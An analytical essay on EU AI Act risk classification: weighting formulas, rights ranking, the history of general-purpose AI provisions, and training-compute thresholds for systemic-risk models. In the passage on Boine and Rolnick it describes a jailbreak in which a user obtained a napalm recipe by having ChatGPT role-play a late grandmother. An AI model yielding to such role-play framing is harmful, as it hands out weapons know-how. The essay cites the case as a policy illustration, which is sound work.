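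The weight formula can correct the matrix only if the assessor scores the danger by its severity. If C, the importance of preventing an epidemic, is set at 16 and the general weights are equal, only a ban falls within the range. But Novelli and colleagues derive C from the magnitude of risk in the scenario, which includes likelihood. An assessor who carried over the matrix's low rating and set C at 2 would find the limited-risk tier acceptable.

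Alexy's full formula also includes the reliability of the evidence on each side, which Novelli and colleagues leave out for simplicity. Restoring it would probably make matters worse by giving less weight to an unprecedented disaster, since the evidence for one is thin and the burden of a ban is fairly certain.

*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as an attempt to reconcile precaution (preventing serious or irreparable harm under uncertainty) with sparing low-risk AI undue burdens. The matrix is much better suited to the second aim. An easy fix would be a severity-first rule that treats any system capable of major harm as at least high-risk until its provider shows that the probability of that harm is below a strict limit. This rule fits the matrix without changing the rest of the method.

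*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes another scenario-based method, which is better suited to such dangers. Assessors start from a system's capabilities and knowledge and work out how these could lead to harm in society. They use tools such as fault trees, which map the branching paths from an incident to its harm, and structured questioning of experts. They then state the full range of harm that a scenario could cause on a six-level scale. Stating a range keeps the worst plausible outcome in view, whereas an assessor who must choose one row of a matrix may settle on the most typical harm.

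### Three uses under the Act

Novelli and colleagues suggest three uses for their method: setting the tiers themselves, contesting a high-risk label, and managing risk inside a firm.

To set tiers, the Commission would define the main drivers for each field in Annex III, the outside risks that count and the general weight of each value. National authorities would then assess particular situations. Novelli and colleagues consider this the least practicable of the three uses, because the Act is modelled on product safety law and was almost finished when they wrote. They also admit that a list of fields makes systems easier to approve and monitor. In an earlier draft of the article, *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues were more ambitious and thought the best solution would probably be to revise part of the regulation.

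Contesting a high-risk label seemed a more promising use for the scenario model while the Act was being drafted. The drafts allowed a firm to show that its listed system posed no significant risk, given the severity, intensity, likelihood and duration of the harm and the people it could affect. They gave no method for combining these factors, which the scenario model would have supplied. But under the Commission's draft reading of Article 6(3), providers make no risk assessment at this step. Unless the Commission changes that reading or the Court of Justice rejects it, providers have little use for the model here.

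Novelli and colleagues would also let firms contest a ban. This seems unwise, because the rating depends so much on the assessor's choices. For a serious harm, lowering the estimated likelihood from 65% to 55% moves a system from unacceptable to high-risk, and the firm making the estimate would have a strong incentive to choose the lower figure.

The proposal fits the final Act best as a tool for internal risk management. Article 9 does not prescribe a method for identifying risks, and the four-part inventory could help a firm think through intended use, foreseeable misuse and existing protections. The paper assigns the duty of risk management to deployers, but the final Act assigns it to providers. That makes the work harder, because a provider does not always know the circumstances in which its customers will use a system.

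The method could also help the Commission extend Annex III, because, as Novelli and colleagues point out, the Act offers no method for comparing a new use with the listed ones. Scenarios may suit this task better than any of the three main uses, because the Commission rarely makes such decisions, can take the time for a long assessment and does not sell the product.

### Cost and uneven enforcement

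Grading every situation takes more work than checking a list, and Novelli and colleagues accept that the extra work could deter firms from investing in or using AI in the short run. To address this, they suggest that the EU could publish the main risk drivers for each field, software could automate part of the assessment, and authorities could begin with a few deployers, perhaps those with less risky systems. In the long run, they expect firms to save money because fewer harmless systems would face heavy obligations.

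The proposal includes no estimate of its costs or savings. Suppose a firm sells a CV-ranking tool to 500 employers with different applicants and different habits of checking the results. If each employer counted as a separate situation, the product would need 500 assessments, more than the 400 the ten inspectors in the earlier example could examine in a year. Published drivers would let the firm group similar employers, but the larger the groups, the more they resemble the fields of use the method was meant to replace.

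The other objection is that national authorities would grade the same product differently. Novelli and colleagues reply that an accurate assessment has to depend on context, and that the Commission would supervise the authorities and the Court of Justice would have the final say. In the earlier draft, they conceded that the model is "only suboptimal" for people who want uniform enforcement.

The reply is convincing where the circumstances differ. If Danish courts let the defence inspect recidivism software and another country's courts do not, different levels are justified. It is less convincing where two authorities see the same facts and score them differently, as national food inspectors did under common EU rules in Fry's example. A provider that sells across the EU has to know before the sale which duties apply. Common weights from the Commission would reduce differences in scoring, but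 assessors would still have to estimate likelihood and severity.

### Ranking rights instead of scoring them

Two of the five scholars, Novelli and Rotolo, returned to the problem with other colleagues in a chapter, *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025). They repeat the climate model and the recidivism example but drop the weight formula. They call the balancing of benefits and harms "a qualitative judgment" and propose to structure it with ranked rights and defeasible reasoning, a kind of logic in which a conclusion holds by default but can be overturned by new facts.

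The assessor lists the situations in which people might use a system, and the rights that each situation promotes or demotes. For example, a university might use the same software to help award scholarships in three situations, each with a different assessment. If the university asks students for consent and stores little data, it promotes privacy, non-discrimination and dignity. If it publishes its criteria but does not ask for consent, it demotes privacy. It then promotes social assistance if it selects students by income, or merit if it selects them by grades.

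The assessor then ranks the rights for each situation. The highest-ranked right prevails by default, but if the situation demotes it, the next one prevails. In an example about a lethal pandemic, a provider quickly trains a system on patients' clinical data without their consent. Privacy ranks above public health, but the situation demotes privacy, so public health prevails. If there were time to ask for consent, the conclusion would change.

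Ferrigno and colleagues return to numbers at the end of the chapter. They score each right by dividing the length of the ranking by the right's position in it, then add the scores of the rights that prevail and subtract those of the rights that the situation demotes. A provider minimises legal risk by designing the system for the set of situations with the highest total. In the pandemic example, public health prevails over privacy, although privacy is ranked first and public health second. Public health scores 2/2 = 1 and privacy scores 2/1 = 2, which gives a total of 1 − 2 = −1. A provider that could choose a better-scoring situation would therefore leave this one out, even though the reasoning a few pages earlier favoured public health.

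The scores also depend only on rank, so they would be the same whether the system exposed ten patients' records or ten million, and whether the pandemic was certain or only possible. The logic is useful for recording why one right outweighed another, but the total leaves out the probability and severity of harm, the two parts of the Act's definition of risk. Ferrigno and colleagues present the chapter as a conceptual framework and leave a complete formal model and working algorithms to later research.

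Rotolo and others have developed the logical side further. *Normative Risk Assessment in the AI Act* (Ferrigno, Billi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DLRisk, which adds rules about obligations to defeasible reasoning. It can rank rights, record when particular facts lower a right's rank, and detect conflicts between rights in a given situation. DLRisk is meant to produce assessments that people can follow step by step, which would help an inspector find the assumption behind a firm's conclusion.

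### Whether balancing belongs in a measure of risk

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) rejects mixing balancing with the measurement of risk, though it does not discuss Novelli's method on this point. It argues that, in law, an assessor must consider the possible harm to each right independently. Balancing comes afterwards and decides which interest prevails, without changing the size of the risk to either. Its own model would therefore give each affected right a separate index of likelihood and severity.

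The recidivism example shows why the order matters. If software is 60% likely to treat poor defendants unfairly, its benefits to public safety do not reduce that likelihood. They may be a reason to accept the risk, but a court should know how high the risk is when it does so. Novelli and colleagues measure likelihood and severity before they apply the weight formula, but the formula can then change the tier. A system could therefore be labeled "limited risk" because it is useful, and people who saw only the label would think it was safe.

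Gasiola and colleagues are closer to Novelli's position. They cite the 2024 article among several attempts to formalise the balancing of rights, and they too would weigh a system's harms against its purpose when classifying it. But they hold that the harm always outweighs the purpose if a system affects the recognised core of a fundamental right. The weight formula has no such limit, because a high enough score for public safety can outweigh any other value. Novelli and colleagues instead rely on the Court of Justice to protect that core.

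An authority could draw on both sides by publishing the likelihood and severity for each right and stating separately which benefits it thinks justify the remaining risk. This would suit a court or hospital whose use of a system is known. For general-purpose AI, Novelli and colleagues think scenarios are the only way to avoid treating every system alike, and Ferrigno and colleagues suggest grouping scenarios into families, such as judicial decisions and legislative drafting for a model that writes legal texts. The assessor must still think of a situation before grading it, and a provider that can name its model's main uses may miss the one that leads to a disaster.

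## General-purpose AI and the proposals to bring it under the Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not mention general-purpose AI. It assigned risk tiers by the use a provider declared, and the developer of a large language model had no particular use to declare. Over the next two and a half years, governments, members of Parliament, companies, academics and campaign groups put forward five main ways to deal with such models. They disagreed about whether duties should fall on the company that trains a model or the one that builds a product with it, and about how many models the law should cover.

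### Why a declared purpose was not enough

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the problem to EU product law, where a manufacturer's duties depend on what the product is for. A company that sells synthetic fabric follows one European standard if the fabric is for building roads and another if it is for dams. Purpose matters in sales law too. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised, because it was too tall for the competitions the buyer wanted it for.

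The intended purpose of a high-risk system determines its tier and affects how accurate the system must be, which groups of people the data must represent and how the provider should test it. The provider of a CV-ranking tool can meet these requirements because it knows that the tool will assess job applicants. The developer of a general-purpose AI model doesn't know whom the model will assess, or whether it will assess anyone. It also may not know what the model can do. GPT-4 could play chess, though badly, probably because its training text included descriptions of games. Researchers also got a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending.

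OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act, but the proposal followed a Commission white paper from February 2020, when the best-known scandals were about biased statistical tools. Boine and Rolnick think this left legislators with three mistaken assumptions: that harm depends on the setting in which people use a system, that it falls on individuals, and that it comes from bad data. They list eight harms from general-purpose AI, including libel, malware and help with weapons of mass destruction, and argue that better data could reduce only one, bias.

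One example used to support the proposals is a drug-discovery model that researchers made look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It produced 40,000 possible chemical weapons. The model had a narrow purpose, so the example shows that a declared purpose can be a poor guide to danger even when a system has one.

Elgesem (2023), in *The AI Act and the risks posed by generative AI models*, asks who benefits from a risk, who decides to take it and who bears the harm. When an employer uses a CV-ranking tool, the employer benefits and decides, while the applicant bears the harm. Most of the listed high-risk uses follow this pattern, and it seems fair that the people who benefit should pay for the safeguards. Generative models don't fit the pattern, because nobody can identify the victims in advance. If someone uses a chatbot to write extremist propaganda, it harms readers who never used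 the chatbot, and the public may stop trusting any source. Telling users that they are talking to a machine doesn't prevent this, since the propagandist already knows.

Elgesem set aside job losses and the loss of control over AI, and considered only harms that studies had already documented. The argument applies at least as well to catastrophic risks, because the victims of an epidemic that someone started with the help of AI would have no connection to the user or the developer.

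### Duties for whoever builds the product

The Council's November 2021 draft stated that a general-purpose system had no intended purpose, so selling one would not trigger any duties. A firm that used such a system for a high-risk purpose would count as its provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

According to Elgesem, Microsoft and Facebook had argued for something similar in the public consultation, saying that developers could hardly reduce the risks of applications they might not know about. In September 2022 a software trade association, BSA (2022), led ten associations in asking the EU to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. In the paper behind that statement, BSA argued that the law should cover only well-defined high-risk scenarios. This is a serious argument about proportion, because the same model can write poems and screen CVs, and only CV screening is on the high-risk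 list. If duties apply to the product rather than the model, the maker of a poetry app avoids the cost of rules it doesn't need.

The main reply was that the firm building the product often can't comply, because it would need access to the training data and to technical information about the model, and would usually have to fine-tune the model as well. Boine and Rolnick pointed out that many of the organisations using high-risk systems are local authorities, schools and emergency services. They expected such organisations to ignore the law, avoid general-purpose AI in high-risk settings, or try to comply without the money or skills to do so.

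Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) made the same case in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act*, citing harms that had already occurred. Models had repeated hate speech against minorities and reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data. Gebru and colleagues argued that developers make choices about data long before anyone builds a product, so a law that applies only from the product stage lets them profit from distant uses without any responsibility for those uses. According to a Mozilla Foundation press release, 57 organisations and individuals signed the brief.

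A firm can filter what its product shows to users, so the brief goes too far in claiming that such harms can only be addressed in the model itself. But leaving everything to the firms would waste a lot of effort. Suppose 400 firms build on one model, and checking it for bias takes 500 hours. If each firm runs its own check, the work takes 200,000 hours in total, and the firms may still not have seen the training data. The developer could instead run the check once and share the results. The firms would still have to test their own products, because a model can be fair at one task and unfair at another.

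Several groups therefore wanted to divide the duties. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), ten civil society organisations, including Access Now and the digital-rights network EDRi, asked legislators to divide responsibility among the parties according to their control, resources and capabilities. The Mozilla Foundation also wanted shared duties, with allowance for open-source projects, whose openness lets outside researchers examine a model.

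Both sides also claimed to speak for European companies. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a warning from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, that leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act could stifle innovation. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, wanted the creators of these systems to share responsibility that would otherwise fall on EU companies alone. Sharing responsibility helps European firms that buy access to models, while exempting developers helps the few that train them. Potential buyers far outnumbered developers in 2022, so ALLAI probably had the better economic argument.

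No version of this proposal covers the case where someone asks a chatbot for help making a virus, because no firm has built a high-risk product and so nobody has a duty.

### High-risk by default

The draft changed direction in May 2022, when France chaired the Council. If people might use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, its provider would now have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance and technical documentation. The provider could avoid these requirements by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in the system's instructions.

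The Council kept this approach in the text it agreed in November 2022 and adopted in December, but left the Commission to decide later how the requirements should apply, after a consultation and an impact assessment. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after member states agreed on the text. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

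The argument for covering these systems by default was that legislators who waited for each dangerous use to appear would always act too late. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) quotes the claim that software can spread to new areas much faster than the EU can adopt new laws.

Opponents replied that the proposals covered too many systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) warned that high-risk duties for all general-purpose AI could deprive the EU of useful low-risk systems. *The Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023) describes a dilemma over language models. Putting them in the high-risk tier might hold back European AI, but the limited-risk tier would require little more than telling users that a machine wrote the answer, which would not help them distinguish true answers from invented ones.

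There was also the practical objection that the high-risk requirements depend on the provider knowing a system's purpose before designing it. To comply in advance, a developer would have to manage one model's risks in scoring exams, assessing asylum claims and controlling a power grid, and use data that represented the people in each setting. Boine and Rolnick considered this impossible and expected providers to exclude high-risk uses in their terms instead.

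Gebru and colleagues call the exclusion a dangerous loophole and compare it to privacy notices, which companies publish and hardly anyone reads. The Council's wording was a little stricter, because a provider could not rely on the exclusion if it had sufficient reasons to expect misuse. The developer of a popular chatbot would nearly always have such reasons. But an authority would have to prove it, and the firm would have most of the evidence.

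### What counts as general-purpose

Each proposal also had to define general-purpose AI, and the definition determined which companies had duties. AlgorithmWatch reproduces the Council's wording, which covered any system that its provider intended for "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. Under this definition, a tool that only turns speech into text could count as general-purpose.

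*The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes defining a general-purpose system as one that can do a range of distinct tasks, or be adapted to do so, including tasks it was not specifically trained for. Under this definition, a speech recognition tool has a fixed purpose even if doctors, lawyers and journalists all use it. The article also distinguishes the ability to do tasks without specific training from the generality of a system that a developer built by combining many single-purpose systems.

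The Future of Life Institute (2022) similarly focused on what a system can do. In its example, a system that recognises both skin cancer and potholes has two intended purposes that are quite different but still known in advance.

Gebru and colleagues preferred the Council's broad definition because they worried that legislators would write a law about chatbots and overlook ordinary statistical models, such as those that hospitals adapt to predict health risks or that governments adapt to allocate welfare benefits. The disagreement arises because people worried about biased decisions have good reason to cover simple models, which make many of those decisions, while people worried about unexpected dangerous abilities can leave them out.

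### Separate duties for foundation models

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. It created a separate set of duties for providers of foundation models, which it defined as AI models that developers train on "broad data at scale", design for general output and can adapt to many distinct tasks. These duties applied whether or not anybody used the model for a high-risk purpose. The provider had to:

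- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity;
- limit the use of energy and other resources;
- document the model for the firms that build on it;
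- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to design them so that their output did not break EU law, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, an adviser to a Christian Democrat member of Parliament, as saying that legislators wanted a view of the whole value chain. A developer could then address a bias in language early on, whatever product the model ended up in.

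In principle, this approach covers the virus example. The provider would have to consider whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that is a foreseeable risk to health. It would also have to produce documentation that a software firm could use when building a CV-ranking tool.

In their *FLI Position Paper* for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel and Uuk (2023) supported these duties but wanted them to cover every general-purpose system. They feared that a separate class of foundation models would reward providers for keeping a model to themselves, since a developer could avoid the duties by refusing to let European firms build on its model. By their reading, Claude was not a foundation model because Anthropic offered it only as a finished product.

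Brakel and Uuk were concerned about both harms that people already suffered, such as discrimination and disinformation, and dangers that had yet to appear. They argued that general-purpose AI could make it cheap for groups outside government to develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and that developers could not predict all the abilities of a large model before training it. They therefore wanted an independent body to examine the provider's quality management and documentation, because a company should not be trusted to certify itself. They also wanted "know your customer" checks, which banks use against financial crime. The developer would ask each firm how it planned to use the model, check later whether it was doing so, and restrict its access if necessary.

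The AI company could have learned from customer checks that its model was screening CVs. These checks would be less useful against a member of the public using an ordinary chatbot account, and would not work at all once a company had published a model's weights.

Industry groups objected to duties on the model itself. In a joint statement, CCIA Europe and 14 other associations urged negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications, not the technology behind them. They complained that Parliament and the member states had abandoned the original approach. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), a German industry paper, warned against obligations that might discourage European companies from developing and using AI.

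Brakel and Uuk replied that investment, talent and computing power would determine Europe's position. They said OpenAI alone had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the United Kingdom. They added that strict rules could build a reputation for trustworthy products, as in aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year. The aviation figures show that an industry can grow under heavy regulation, but not that the regulation caused the growth or that it would help a small European developer catch up with an American one.

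Boine and Rolnick thought Parliament's text was much better than the earlier versions but doubted that providers could meet all of its requirements. Nobody could make a general-purpose AI model predictable in 2023, because there were far too many possible inputs to test and nobody could fully trace how a model arrived at an answer. Boine and Rolnick still thought lawmakers should decide what protection people need rather than lower the requirements, and that companies should release a model only once they can provide that protection.

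Another concern was that providers would judge their own risks. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic said that AI might pose catastrophic risks within a few years, while Meta rejected this view. Under self-assessment, the more worried company would take longer to release its models and would lose customers to the less worried one. This differs from risk hacking because the company that underestimates the danger may be sincere.

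Boine and Rolnick's own proposals were mostly about making information public. Companies would disclose the quick fixes they make when users find a way around a model's restrictions. For example, one user got a recipe for napalm by asking ChatGPT to imitate a late grandmother who used to recite it at bedtime. Blocking that request leaves the underlying weakness in place, and a public list of such fixes would show how often companies do this. The list could also help attackers find weaknesses. Boine and Rolnick also wanted a public database of incidents, including crimes and harms to society as a whole, and a way for AI company employees to report dangers directly to the authorities.

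### Tiers among models

By autumn 2023 negotiators were looking for a middle way between no duties and the same duties for every model. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, proposed three tiers in The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023):

| Tier | What it covers | Providers at the time | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems | Products such as chatbots and image generators | Over 400 | A small set |
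| Type-I models | General-purpose AI models below the cutting edge | About 14 | A larger set |
| Type-II models | Cutting-edge general-purpose AI models | About 10 | The full set |

Six of the companies in the Type-I tier also had a Type-II model, so only about 18 companies would have had duties for models. The others would have had the lightest duties, for the products they built on those models. This answers much of the concern about small European firms, since a startup that builds on another company's model would not have to investigate that model.

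The Future Society sorted models by generality, meaning how many different things they can do. It argued that generality predicts risk quite well, and that regulators could use training compute as a stand-in for it. A company knows how much compute it plans to use, because compute is one of its main costs. Regulators would adjust the compute threshold over time and replace it once they had a better measure.

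Two months later, Bommasani (2023), in *Drawing Lines*, for Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, examined four ways to sort models:

| Basis | What an authority would look at | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The size of the company | Startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic had built some of the most influential models |
| Resources | Training compute or data | Compute measures what a company spends, not what the model does to society |
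| Evaluations | Scores on tests of ability and risk | The tests were not yet good enough |
| Impact | How many products or people depend on the model | Nobody was tracking this, and it becomes known only after release |

Bommasani accepted that compute is easy to measure and that a company can estimate it before training. But researchers had shown only that more compute makes a language model better at predicting the next word, not that it makes the model more dangerous, and compute doesn't indicate how many people will use a model. Image generators need far less compute than language models, yet Stable Diffusion had already contributed to AI-generated pornography. A threshold low enough to include it would also include many harmless language models. Developers can also improve a finished model considerably with methods that need little extra compute, such as training it on human feedback.

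Bommasani preferred to base tiers on impact. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and regulators could likewise put the strictest AI duties on the most widely used models. Few people use a model directly, so Bommasani proposed counting the products built on it. Parliament already wanted providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database. If providers also had to name the general-purpose AI models inside those systems, an authority could see how many high-risk systems depended on each model, and in how many areas.

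This would have been a useful and inexpensive addition. It works for models with published weights because the information comes from the firm that builds the product. But Bommasani admits that the proposal leaves out products that are not high-risk, and that authorities could not intervene while a company was still developing the model. The later delay of the high-risk duties to December 2027 would also have left the database with few entries for years.

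Impact is a suitable measure for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bias or disinformation, but a poor one for catastrophic risk, where one user may be enough. A model with 50 customers could help one of them cause an epidemic, while a customer service model with millions of users might be unable to do so. Compute or capability is a better basis for regulating catastrophic risk because an authority can apply either measure before release. The choice between The Future Society's tiers and Bommasani's therefore depends partly on which kind of harm the rules should address. Bommasani also suggested combining several measures, an option Parliament had raised too, and this seems the most sensible approach.

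DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, rejected the idea of singling out "highly capable" or "high impact" models, arguing that the criteria were not clearly linked to the risk of the systems that firms would build with those models. This is a fair objection where the risk lies in the products, but it doesn't address dangers that come from the model's own abilities.

### Codes of conduct

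Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, favoured stricter rules for more powerful models, and the negotiations initially made progress. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy broke with this approach in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology, since the "inherent risks" lay in how people applied it. For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct and opposed dividing the models into two tiers.

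The mandatory part was a model card, a short public description of a model. It would state, for example, the number of parameters, the intended uses and limits, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An AI governance body could check whether developers were publishing these cards. The governments wanted no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches.

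According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, an earlier idea was to bind only the largest providers, which were mostly American. The three governments behind the paper feared this would make smaller European providers less competitive because customers would trust them less, so they wanted the same light rules for everyone.

The reaction was hostile. Euractiv (2023) quoted an unnamed Parliament official who called the paper "a declaration of war". Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed the position to pressure from two AI developers, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, and said the proposal amounted to a declaration of lofty principles with no outside check. This is a little unfair, since the paper did provide for a body that could check model cards. The stronger criticism is that the check would cover only transparency. A developer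 that found during red-teaming that its model could help make a weapon would have to publish the finding, and could be sanctioned only for failures of transparency. For a catastrophic risk, sanctions that follow repeated breaches would clearly come too late.

The paper also undermines its own premise that the danger lies in applications. The three governments wanted the codes to ensure that foundation models were secure against abuse, which would be unnecessary if the models themselves posed no danger.

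For a few weeks the whole AI Act seemed at risk. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that Parliament wanted binding rules in the text, and that its co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, had mentioned leaving the details to later implementing acts as a possible but unwelcome solution. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the Commission had offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. On 28 November AI experts warned the German government in a letter against dropping foundation models from the law.

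### The deal of December 2023

Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour marathon. They replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", defined by the ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. This definition is closer to the task-based one on the OECD's site than to the Council's list of general functions.

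The structure most resembles The Future Society's blueprint. Duties increase from generative systems through ordinary general-purpose AI models to the most capable ones, and the law again uses a training compute threshold as a proxy for capability. Negotiators didn't necessarily copy the blueprint, since the Spanish presidency had been working on its own graduated approach.

Other proposals survive in part. Parliament won binding duties for developers, but many of the duties it wanted for every foundation model now apply only to the top class, or not at all. The Act took from the three-country paper a documentation requirement similar to its model card and a larger role for codes. Providers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply, but the duties are legally binding and breaches can lead to fines. A software firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on a rented model still has the provider's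 duties for the tool, as under the Council's first draft, but it now also has a right to information from the model's developer.

The Council's high-risk default was dropped from the rules for models. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines brought back a similar one for general-purpose assistants, but with a stricter test for excluding high-risk uses.

Developers of smaller models gained most from the compromise. Friedl and Gil Gasiola (2024), in *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act's rules for models don't require these developers to reduce discrimination, unreliable answers or breaches of privacy. Most of the documentation duties don't apply either if a developer publishes a model under a free and open licence and the model isn't in the top class. People who had argued from present harms therefore got much less than Parliament had offered them, while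 those worried about catastrophic risks got more, because the strictest duties apply to the models they feared most.

Sharing information along the supply chain has also become harder since 2023. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the Act's approach arguably suits traditional and even generative AI, but is less suitable for agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. It argues that agents widen the gaps in what model developers, system providers and deployers know. Juijn's *Advanced AI*, written for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, proposes a further tier for models that pose severe systemic risk.

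Friedl and Gil Gasiola object to using training compute because it describes a model's technical size and not its effect on society. In February 2024, they estimated that fewer than a handful of models would be in the top class.

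## How a model is classed as posing systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties for models apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model falls into this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. To classify a model, a provider mostly counts the arithmetic operations used to train it, whereas it classifies an AI system by comparing the system's declared use with a list.

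### Which models are general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of products. The definition includes no numerical threshold, so a company with a medium-sized model could hardly tell whether it had any duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its provider used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn written prompts into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

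The Commission chose training compute because it is roughly proportional to a model's size times the amount of its training data, so one number can represent both. A recital of the Act mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and training a model of that size on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 operations. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 because its examples of models below that level came from academic groups and research nonprofits, and it did not consider them typical of the models the Act should cover.

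The number is only a starting point. A model above it that can do only a few things is not general-purpose, and a model below it that can do many things is. The guidelines include these examples:

| Model | Training compute | Meets the criterion | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad web text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Language model with a narrow range of abilities | 10^22 | No | No |
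| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes | Not if it can only transcribe |
| Music from written lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | Not if it can only make music |
| Chess or weather modelling | 10^24 | No | Not if it can do nothing else |

Like the definition proposed on the OECD's policy site, the guidelines look at how many different tasks a model can do.

In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) objects that lawmakers invented the category and that AI researchers hardly used the term before. She thinks a fixed label makes a fast-changing field look easier to classify than it is. Laws often need categories that scientists don't use, so this alone is not a serious defect. The practical problem is that the hard cases depend on how many tasks make a "wide range", and nobody has settled that. Sun and colleagues mention one possible test, a framework by Burden and others that would examine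 four groups of abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

### High-impact capabilities

A general-purpose AI model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which under Article 3(64) means abilities at least equal to those seen in the leading models of this type. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, technical tools such as benchmarks should be used to assess whether a model has these capabilities. Under Article 51, any general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have them.

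The Act defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models, but its compute threshold is fixed, so a model that was among the best in the world in 2023 may be mediocre in 2026 and still be above 10^25. A relative definition also fits catastrophic risk badly. Suppose a model could give a competent biologist real help in making a virus in 2026, when it matched the best models. By 2028 it no longer matches them, but its help is as useful as before. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, the European Commission expects the top class to change over time, partly because society may adapt to more capable AI. Such adaptation would justify removing the older model from the class only if defences against the virus had improved.

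### Counting the operations

For a language model, a provider can estimate training compute from two numbers:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict one token, a computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, so the total is about 6 operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent ones do, only those parameters count.

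Suppose a company trains two models on 15 trillion tokens each. With 400 billion parameters, the training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. With 70 billion parameters, it is 6.3 × 10^24, which is too low for the presumption. Meta's Llama 3.1 models of 2024 included roughly these two sizes.

The guidelines also let a provider calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data on GPT-4, which OpenAI reportedly trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of that speed for 95 days, they did about 2 × 10^25 operations in total, or about twice the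 threshold.

Under Recital 111 of the Act, which the guidelines follow, a model's training total includes the compute used for all activities meant to improve its capabilities before deployment. These include pretraining, which is the first long run over internet text, as well as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, therefore counts. If the company in the example used another 4 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning for its smaller model, the total would rise to 1.03 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply.

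The recital mentions generating synthetic data but not training the model that generates it. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of training text for the smaller one. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, this adds 8 × 10^23 operations, bringing the smaller model's total to about 7.1 × 10^24. That total does not include the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model.

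### Modified models

Many firms adapt models that other companies have trained. Under the guidelines, a firm normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the firm doesn't know the original training compute and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 instead. A firm that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its own changes, except that systemic-risk duties are not limited to those changes.

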